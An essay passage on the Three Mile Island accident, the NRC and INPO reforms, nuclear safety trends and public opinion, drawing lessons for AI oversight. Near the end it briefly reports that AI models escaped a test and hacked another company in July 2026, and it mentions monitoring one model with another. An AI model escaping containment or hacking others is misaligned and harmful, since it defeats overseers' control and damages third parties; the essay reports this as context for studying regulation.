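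No one seems to have decided to hide the danger. Dunn's proposal needed approval from people in several departments, none of whom had a deadline or clear responsibility for the final answer. The NRC knew about Davis-Besse but treated it mainly as a faulty valve at one plant. The operators at Three Mile Island, who most needed the warning, depended on all these people to pass it on.

### Bad organisation, or a system too complex to run safely?

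The Kemeny Commission blamed the organisations that built, ran and regulated the plant. The Davis-Besse incident strongly supports this view. Two crews working for different companies made the same mistake, so replacing the individuals would probably not have helped. The crews shared a supplier, its advice and a regulator. On this view, the remedy is to improve the organisations through better training, clearer instructions and a reliable way to learn from small failures. This remedy assumes that people can run a dangerous technology safely if they are well enough organised.

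The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this too hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to work out what is wrong.

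Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, the people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, while in a tightly coupled one, they must follow central instructions exactly and immediately. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. Extra safety equipment might not help, because each new device adds ways for things to interact. For example, the light that the owner of Three Mile Island installed to reveal a stuck valve helped to hide one during the accident.

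Perrow proposed asking whether society needs a technology enough to accept its accidents. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted some technologies, such as genetic engineering, and tried to improve the rest, including chemical plants and aviation.

The main objection is that Three Mile Island was not the unforeseeable accident that Perrow's theory describes. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, made this case in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). Dunn had foreseen the crucial mistake and written an instruction that would probably have prevented it. Perrow answered that such warnings are easy to pick out after an accident, but hard to distinguish beforehand from the many that come to nothing. This is a fair point about the warnings a busy engineer receives, but it is weaker here because the failure had already happened at a working reactor.

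Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable also leaves out how often they will happen. If each of 400 reactors had a serious accident once every 10,000 years on average, there would be one somewhere about every 25 years. If better management made accidents ten times rarer, there would be one about every 250 years. Accidents would be inevitable at either rate, but many people would accept the technology only at the lower one.

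### When people get used to warning signs

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers a third explanation, normalised deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until managers approved a launch in freezing weather and the seals failed.

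Barkett and colleagues name four causes of this drift. Commercial or political pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success makes people overconfident. Information gets stuck between departments, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

At Three Mile Island, a temperature above 200°F in the pipe leading from the relief valve was supposed to indicate that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking for weeks, and operators had grown used to readings around that level. During the accident the temperature rose as high as 285°F, and they dismissed it.

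The rest of the case is less convincing. Barkett and colleagues write that the reactor had accumulated years of minor anomalies, but it had first sustained a chain reaction exactly one year before the accident. They also say that people raised concerns and were overruled in all three of their disasters: Three Mile Island, *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. That is true of *Challenger*, where managers heard the engineers' objections and decided to launch, but at B&W nobody with the authority to act on Dunn's warning made a decision.

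The paper finds all four causes at today's AI companies. They compete intensely, and may treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. Safety researchers often work apart from the people who decide on releases, and companies write and apply most of the safety rules that bind them. The remedy is to keep such habits from forming:

- Safety staff should be able to stop a release without being overruled by managers who want it out.
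- Managers should have to answer safety objections in writing.
- Each new model should need fresh evidence of safety, regardless of how well earlier ones behaved.
- Outside investigators should publish what they find, and staff should be able to report problems anonymously.

A written answer within a fixed time would also have helped Dunn, whichever explanation is right. The three explanations disagree more about adding new safeguards. Suppose an AI company installs a second model to monitor the first for dangerous behaviour. On the Kemeny Commission's view, this is worthwhile if staff understand the monitor and know how to respond to its alarms. Perrow would expect the two models to interact in ways nobody planned. Someone worried about normalised deviance would check how many of the monitor's alarms staff already ignore.

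Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence about AI is also consistent with companies learning from experience. They suggest checking what prompts companies to change their safety policies, which can be done without waiting for a disaster. If companies usually revise their policies after new findings about risk, they are probably learning, but if they loosen them whenever a competitor releases a model, standards are probably slipping.

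### What one accident can prove

A single accident can refute a very confident prediction. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated the chance of a major core-damaging accident at one in 100 million for each year a reactor operated. By March 1979, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of at least one such accident by then would have been about four in a million.

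One accident is much less useful for estimating the true rate. One accident in 400 reactor-years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 70 reactor-years to one in 16,000. A country with 70 reactors would expect about one accident a year at the highest of these rates and less than one every two centuries at the lowest.

A thorough investigation can also establish how a failure happened, often in more detail than decades of statistics can. Investigators know what the light showed, when the operator cut the pumps and which managers received Dunn's warning. But they looked for unheeded warnings only after the core had melted. Nobody made a comparable search at plants that ran without trouble, where engineers may have written equally urgent memos that also went unanswered. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from the lost memo how much more dangerous B&W's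 habits were than other companies'.

The Kemeny Commission had studied one accident at one plant, and it called for fundamental changes in the nuclear industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical". It did not claim that its recommendations would be enough to make nuclear power safe. Investigators could show that better instructions would probably have saved this reactor, but the reforms could be judged only by the later record of other plants.

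## How United States nuclear oversight changed after the accident, and whether it worked

The Kemeny Commission made 44 recommendations, and the American government and nuclear industry adopted most of them. In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, Carter (1979) said he agreed fully with the recommendations. He also said the country could not abandon nuclear power or stop building plants for long, because it was trying to import less oil. The NRC had stopped issuing new licences while it tightened its rules, and Carter urged it to finish within six months.

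### What the NRC changed

The NRC combined the advice of several inquiries into an action plan. By 1985, companies had completed 84% of the plan's tasks at the 51 plants with available information, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

Some changes dealt with particular steps in the accident. The NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) describes a new automatic shutdown that stops the reactor as soon as feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators, runs low. This makes the relief valve less likely to open.

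Companies also had to review their control rooms. They listed what operators would need to do in an emergency, worked out which readings and controls each task required, and checked whether the room provided them. They added a display that shows the most important readings together. In April 1989, ten years after the accident, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had still not made some control-room improvements, according to an NRC list.

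After the accident, operators had to study how heat and water behave in a damaged reactor and practise on a simulator. The NRC raised the pass mark for their exams and added a simulator test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took charge of emergency planning outside the plants, and companies began holding regular drills with state and local officials. The NRC replaced its improvised emergency centre with one staffed 24 hours a day.

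The resident inspector programme began before the accident, although it is often described as a result. Inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. According to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), the government began a trial in June 1974 with two inspectors who lived near the plants they covered. The NRC approved the programme in 1977 and sent inspectors to 20 sites in 1978.

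The accident at first slowed the resident inspector programme, because the NRC needed the staff at Three Mile Island. According to an NRC document from that autumn, the agency had only 40 resident inspectors by the end of September 1979, nine fewer than it had planned. It then aimed for 157 within a year. By 1981 it had resident inspectors at every operating plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. To keep inspectors independent, the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant and discourages them from socialising with the plant's employees.

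The NRC also set up an office in 1979 to study failures at any plant and warn the other plants about them. It worked separately from the staff who licensed reactors.

### Which recommendations were refused

The Kemeny Commission wanted to abolish the NRC's five-member commission and put one administrator in charge. Four of the five commissioners opposed this. Carter instead proposed giving the chairman more authority, especially in emergencies, and Congress let the plan become law in 1980. The Senate voted for a single administrator in 1988, but the House did not act.

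The Kemeny Commission also wanted a permanent committee of outsiders to watch both the NRC and the industry. Carter created one in March 1980 under Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona. It issued a report in July 1981 and was then abolished. A few years later, Congress asked whether an independent organisation should investigate nuclear accidents. The NRC decided that its new office for studying failures was independent enough, although that office reported to the agency's top manager.

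Another recommendation would have let the NRC's committee of expert advisers argue safety points as a party in licensing hearings. Both the committee and the NRC thought this would make the experts behave like litigants, so the committee kept its advisory role.

The Kemeny Commission wanted the NRC to presume in favour of a safety improvement unless its costs clearly outweighed its benefits. The NRC accepted this principle, but under the rule it adopted, the agency generally has to justify improvements beyond "adequate protection". Plants must provide that level of protection whatever the cost, but to require more at an existing plant, the NRC generally has to show that the improvement is substantial and worth its cost.

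### A slow start for risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely an accident is by combining the failure rates of parts and people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its feedwater once a year, the relief valve then sticks open one time in 50, and the operators wrongly cut the emergency cooling one time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three happen together about once in 500 years (1 × 1/50 × 1/10). Training that reduced the operators' error rate to one in 100 would lower that to about once in 5,000 years.

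The answer is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. Both crews that faced this sequence, in 1977 and 1979, cut the cooling. If nearly every crew would have done the same, the accident would happen at the example plant about once in 50 years on average.

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, according to an NRC history. It found that small leaks and human error were major sources of danger, which the accident soon confirmed. But reviewers had criticised the study for understating its uncertainty, and in January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary.

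The accident revived interest in risk assessment, but regulators adopted it slowly. The NRC did not ask every plant to search systematically for its own vulnerabilities to severe accidents until November 1988. In 1995, twenty years after the first study, it adopted a general policy of using risk assessment in regulation.

### How INPO works

Reactor owners created INPO, their own inspection body, without waiting for a government order. The Kemeny Commission then named it as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). INPO has about 300 employees and 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). Its members fund its work, and their chief executives sit on its board.

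INPO's inspection teams, which include engineers from other companies, compare each plant with the best practice elsewhere. They record each shortcoming and its causes, then follow up with the plant. INPO also examines the operating company's head office, which the NRC seldom does. Between visits, it collects data from every plant on equipment, power output and incidents.

INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but its president has traditionally shown them to the members' chief executives at a closed annual meeting. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face colleagues who know about it. Those colleagues have good reason to care, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. Rees, who named the book *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger, describes the industry's self-regulation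 as a surprising success.

The ratings can also affect a company's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is jointly owned by the companies it insures, covers damage to their plants. By 1984 it required companies to let it see INPO's reports. Insurance can make a company less careful, since someone else will pay for an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. INPO's reports give NEIL the results of detailed inspections that NEIL would otherwise have to carry out itself.

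INPO's most official power is over training. Every six years, a five-person board chosen from INPO's pool of accreditors decides whether to renew approval of a company's training programmes. Three of the five members come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks the accreditation process each year and relies on it to enforce its own training rule.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant was a test of whether INPO could change a company that did not want to listen. Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's main owner. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

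INPO had warned the company about declining performance in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a 5. INPO counted 431 shortcomings in one evaluation, and Pate told the chief executive that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need", according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by TMIA, a campaign group. The NRC found similar problems in 1986, including sloppy work and complacency. That autumn, INPO raised the rating to a 4.

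On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's interviews later turned up reports of video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The NRC testified to Congress that supervisors knew about the sleeping. Engineers from General Electric, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional, reported it to the NRC after telling the company's managers without success.

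The company blamed the operators and the plant's management. At a meeting in October 1987, its chief executive asked INPO's team why it was bringing up all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation.

Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the company's board. The letter called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the corporate leadership. Pate also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC. Within months the company's president resigned and its chief executive announced an early retirement. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), and allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. NRC staff said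 the changes had reached the "root causes" of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

The case is good evidence that INPO could put pressure on a company's top executives, but it is less clear that INPO could do so alone. Its private warnings had failed for more than two years, and by the time of Pate's letter, the plant was closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. INPO and the NRC had both recognised the bad management, but neither discovered that operators were sleeping on duty until outsiders complained.

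The improvement also did not last across the whole plant. Security guards were later found to have slept on the job with their managers' knowledge, and the NRC responded in 2008 with a fairly mild finding. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts that response with the 1987 shutdown.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the 1977 incident had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly.

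There had been signs for years, including rust that repeatedly clogged the filters of radiation monitors and a photograph from 2000 that showed reddish deposits running down the lid. Staff kept changing the filters and cleaned off only some of the deposits. Normalised deviance fits this case much better than it fits Three Mile Island.

The NRC also had a chance to find the hole earlier. In 2001 it asked plants of this kind to check their nozzles by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but let it run until mid-February. They relied partly on a risk estimate that covered a broken nozzle but not corrosion of the lid. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost had strongly influenced the decision.

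INPO's evaluators had also visited the plant but did not get the company to deal with the leak. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the company and the industry had all failed to learn from earlier leaks at other plants. INPO and the NRC's office for studying incidents had been set up to prevent this failure. Two sets of inspectors provide less protection than they seem to if both trust the company's account of its plant.

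### Did plants become safer?

The available figures improved a great deal. The first three rows below come from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, and the last comes from the US Energy Information Administration. A capacity factor is the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all year.

| | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
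| **Automatic emergency shutdowns** | More than 500, or over 5 per reactor | About 50, or 0.5 per reactor |
| **Significant events per reactor** | Almost 2.5 | 0.1 |
| **Total radiation dose to workers** | – | Less than 20% of the 1985 dose |
| **Average capacity factor** | 58% | 92% |

A "significant event" has serious implications for safety, such as the failure of safety equipment or a shutdown with complications. An emergency shutdown is less serious, since the protective system worked. But each shutdown strains the equipment, and the operators or backup systems could fail during it.

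These figures start six years after the accident, so they are a poor before-and-after test. Data on capacity factors go back further. The average fell from about 65% in 1978 to 54% by 1983 and did not pass its 1978 level until 1990. The total dose to workers at the average reactor initially rose, from about 500 person-rem in 1978 to nearly 800 in 1980, partly because they had to work in radioactive areas to make the required changes. Some of the later fall in doses therefore came from finishing that work.

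No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. American reactors have run for about 4,700 reactor-years in that time, compared with 400 before the accident. At the old rate of one accident in 400 reactor-years, there should have been about 12 more, but that rate is very uncertain. If the risk had stayed constant, a single accident in all 5,100 reactor-years would have had about an 8% chance of falling in the first 400. So the record suggests, but does not prove, that reactors became safer.

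In 1985 an NRC commissioner cited an agency estimate of about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years, according to *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a critical report by the watchdog group POGO. No such accident happened, but by that estimate there was about an even chance that none would.

### What caused the improvement?

Companies had completed most of the action plan by 1985, and resident inspectors were already at every plant, yet reactors still averaged more than five emergency shutdowns each that year. The new equipment and rules alone did not make plants reliable straight away. New training and better management may have taken years to work, and INPO's pressure on executives also built up over the 1980s.

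The plants themselves also changed after the early 1980s, when many were new. New plants tend to break down more often while their staff find faulty parts and learn to run them. Few reactors opened after 1990, and several of the worst performers closed, which improved average performance even if no surviving plant got better. Aging eventually makes breakdowns more likely, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse showed.

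Companies also had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple shutdown costs about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). That incentive grew in the late 1990s, when many states stopped setting the price of electricity by the cost of producing it. About half of the country's reactors went to independent companies that earned money only when they sold power.

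*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) isolated the effect of these sales by comparing changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman's summary for LSE (2014) reports fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower doses to workers, though Hausman warns that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

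Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, rechecked the result for emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The sales may have helped a little, but they cannot explain most of the fall in emergency shutdowns, because much of it happened before the first sales in 1999.

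Researchers cannot study INPO in the same way because every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare. Camacho mentions a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's work and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This is useful evidence that INPO worked, but it depends on assumptions about what the plants would have done without INPO.

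It is also hard to credit strict enforcement for the gains of the 1990s. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts that Congress threatened the NRC's budget in those years and that the agency's fines and citations then dropped sharply. Plants still kept getting more reliable. The figures are compatible with two explanations. INPO, better training and the companies' own interests may have been producing most of the improvement by then. Or the plants may still have been benefiting from the stricter enforcement of the 1980s while problems like the one at Davis-Besse grew unnoticed.

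### A new test in 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and rewrite its regulations by November 2026. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, responded with a long list of requests in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). Its requests included dropping some routine inspections and allowing fewer resident inspectors, or none, at new reactors with a low estimated risk. It also wanted a narrower role for the NRC's expert advisers and permission to build reactors nearer to towns, whereas the Kemeny Commission had asked for stronger advisers and remote sites.

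The institute says none of this would lower safety standards and that inspectors could focus on larger risks. It has a reasonable point about inspections that never find anything important, and some new reactors are much smaller than the one at Three Mile Island. But it also cites the industry's decades of good performance, which the plants achieved with the inspectors in place.

The NRC has since made plans to reduce inspections at power plants. Ho Nieh, its chair, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". So the government is relying more on INPO just as many new companies hesitate to join it. In April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for testing new reactors that belonged to INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to Aalo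 Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Oklo said it hoped to join the supplier programme within the year.

These companies' hesitation doesn't prove that they care little about safety, because some have only a design so far and INPO built its methods around large conventional plants. But a start-up with no other reactors to protect has less to lose from a damaged reputation than an old utility with ten. The test programme runs under the Department of Energy instead of the NRC, and Place told Gallier in January that INPO had not yet decided what it would do there.

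On July 21, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member. It is building a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium in Wyoming and plans to apply to the NRC for an operating licence by March 2028. Its entry shows that INPO can attract a newcomer with an unfamiliar design, but it is weaker evidence about the companies that are holding back from joining, because TerraPower was already in the supplier programme and had chosen the ordinary NRC licensing process.

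If the NRC cuts inspections, the older plants will provide a rough test of the effect. With about 50 emergency shutdowns a year, chance would typically move the total by about seven either way, so a rise to 65 or more would be a warning sign. Slow damage like the corrosion at Davis-Besse would not show up in the shutdown total until something broke.

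## Public opinion and costs after nuclear accidents

Three Mile Island also changed what Americans thought of nuclear power. Some people conclude that a dangerous industry should accept rules before an accident turns the public against it. Others conclude that frightened governments write bad rules, and that the reaction to the accident did more harm than the accident. Both arguments now come up in debates about AI.

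### How opinion moved

Before the Three Mile Island accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it, according to the polls that Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap compiled in *Nuclear Power* (1994). Just afterwards, roughly 45% were on each side.

Public support for nuclear power fell after the Three Mile Island accident, then partly recovered. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* follows a repeated Harris poll question on whether people favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. Supporters led by 26 percentage points before the accident, 1 point shortly after it, and 19 points by August 1979. Opponents moved ahead in two polls in October and November, around the time the Kemeny Commission published its report, but by January 1980 supporters led again by 12 points.

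The recovery did not last. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa describes the public as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed only after Chernobyl in 1986. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it. The polls cannot show whether opinion would have recovered fully if Chernobyl had not happened.

Opposition was also growing before the accident. In October 1978, 56% of people told Harris they would oppose a nuclear plant in their own community, and 35% were in favour. The answers had hardly changed when another poll repeated the question shortly after the accident. The share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose only slightly, from 28% the previous October to 30% a week after the accident.

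The wording of a poll question could affect responses more than the accident did. Resources compared twelve post-accident poll questions that linked new plants to safety, and found that opposition varied by about 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question offered. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt until the safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

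### The film, the press and the company

*The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, opened less than two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident. *Time* and *Newsweek* both drew on the film in their coverage. Little else was in the news that week, and the television networks gave the accident about 40% of their evening news.

Reassurances from Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, added to the alarm. One spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", and soon afterwards the NRC said a meltdown was possible. The company's staff were confused, but many people thought they were lying. Many residents who left the area said the conflicting information was one reason, and majorities in several polls accused the company of concealing the danger.

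Nobody can separate the effect of the film from that of the accident, because they came so close together. The opposition that Harris found the previous October predates the film, but the film may help explain why the public paid so much more attention to Three Mile Island than to earlier American reactor accidents, some of which had killed people.

### A warning shot

AI policy researchers use "warning shot" to mean a visible accident, short of catastrophe, that could move the public and governments to act. Three Mile Island is a natural example because it did little physical harm, but President Carter still set up a commission within two weeks.

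The reaction to Three Mile Island suggests that people do not have to understand a technology to demand better control of it. In a New York Times poll, 36% thought the accident could end in a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce. Distrust also made the reaction stronger, and Americans already distrust AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders in September 2026.

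Three Mile Island is one accident, so it is weak evidence about the next one. People may find a reactor meltdown easier to imagine than an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. American politics is also more partisan than it was in 1979, and the AI industry may have more power to block legislation than the nuclear industry had.

Public alarm does not always change policy either. Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak compared European countries in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995). Public support for nuclear power was similar in France and Germany, but the German anti-nuclear movement gained a strong ally in the new Green Party and largely stopped construction. The French movement had no such ally and failed. The strength of each country's reaction to Chernobyl also had little to do with how much radiation reached it. A very damaging AI accident could therefore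 lead to less regulation than a smaller one that happened when reformers had powerful allies.

### Did the accident kill American nuclear power?

American power companies had nearly stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
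| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 |

From 1975 to 1978, companies cancelled 37 reactors and ordered 13. They ordered none from 1979 to 2003. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot have caused the collapse in orders, which came first, but it may have helped prevent a recovery.

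The accident is a more plausible cause of some of the later cancellations. Companies cancelled 46 orders in the five years before 1979 and 54 in the five years from 1979, when they had fewer unfinished reactors left to cancel. Cancellations rose from about 23% to about 43% of the reactors that were on order at some point in each period and not yet running when it began. If the share had stayed at 23%, there would have been about 25 fewer cancellations. Other possible causes include very high interest rates and a deep recession in the early 1980s. Visualizing Energy's *Watch the History of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* also lists rising construction costs, construction times that often exceeded a decade, and weaker growth in electricity demand.

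The US nuclear industry's output grew in the decade after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. At the end of 1978, companies had 125 reactors on order that were not yet operating. They later cancelled 71 and got full-power licences for 51, and construction of the other three had stopped by 2003. Because of the 51 licensed reactors, nuclear plants produced more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1979, and their share of the country's supply rose from 11% to 19%.

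### Why reactors became so expensive

American reactors were getting much more expensive to build even before the Three Mile Island accident. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that construction costs nearly tripled among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Reactors finished after it generally cost much more still. But costs rose more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea, so Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power does not have to keep getting more expensive.

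Their figures are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in a 2017 reply that overnight costs leave out much of the cost of delay, and that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures.

Interest makes construction delays expensive. Suppose a company spends the same amount each year and borrows all of it at 10%. Interest adds a little over a third to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build, but about nine-tenths if construction takes twelve. A regulator that delays construction by repeatedly changing its requirements can therefore make a plant far more expensive, even if the new equipment is cheap.

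*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware. Safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. These findings suggest that regulation did not cause the whole increase, although stricter rules may have led to some of the extra supervision. The period began three years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the totals do not show how much the accident added to costs.

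### Did the reaction cost lives?

The radiation from Three Mile Island would be expected to cause about one fatal cancer. Air pollution from coal kills far more people. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity generation and health* (2007) that air pollution from European coal plants causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A 1-gigawatt reactor running at 60% of capacity on average produces about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. At the estimated rate, a coal plant generating the same amount would kill about 130 people a year.

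So the argument is sound if the accident stopped even one reactor that would have replaced coal. The total number of deaths is much harder to estimate. If the accident caused all of the roughly 25 extra cancellations, and each of those reactors would have replaced coal, the reaction caused more than 3,000 deaths a year. Neither assumption is likely to be true. Companies cancelled some reactors because they no longer expected enough demand, so there may have been little electricity to replace.

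More direct evidence comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which had to shut down all five of its active reactors in 1985 because of regulatory action. Two restarted in 1988, one in 1991 and one in 1995. *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (Severnini, 2017) found that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity. Air pollution rose near those plants, and babies' health may have suffered in the places with the largest increases.

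This is good evidence that closing a working reactor can hurt people if coal replaces it. It does not show that the regulators were wrong, because the shutdown may have prevented an accident, and that benefit would not appear in the pollution figures. The case is also about stricter enforcement at existing plants, so it offers little evidence about whether the accident stopped companies from building new ones.

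### What Americans say about regulating AI

Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked another company in July 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred faster development. In March 2026, 74% of 1,397 adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

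The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65% of 1,330 adults in February and March to 68% of 1,320 in June and July, which could be chance. The poll is a poor test of how the July incidents affected opinion, because the pollsters did about half of the second round of interviews in June and finished on July 19.

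Other pollsters repeated questions after the summer. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides two of the comparisons below.

| What people said | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| They want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
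| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

The incidents seem to have done little to change whether people expect AI to harm them. The larger shift came earlier, after April 2025, when only 44% expected more harm than good. Opinion of nuclear power had also been worsening before the accident that drew public attention.

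The share of people who considered AI a priority nearly doubled between August and October, though inflation was still a priority for 61%. The hacking incident was only one possible cause of the increase, because leading AI executives also called for slower development in September and the midterm elections were approaching.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance. In the same poll, 55% thought slower AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

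Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation. In a survey of 2,980 people that October, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). The parties differ more about the pace of AI development. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans agreed that AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

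These majorities do not necessarily want an international regulator. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, and 33% chose a new federal agency. Only 21% chose an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, the same share as chose AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found more support for international bodies when it asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. "International scientific organizations" were among the top choices. People may trust foreign scientists more than the UN, or the word "scientific" may have made the option more appealing.

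Local opposition to AI data centres is already stronger than it was to reactors before Three Mile Island. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten people opposed having one near them. But their reasons are partly different from those for opposing reactors. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Even a safety regulator that did its job perfectly could leave those complaints unresolved.

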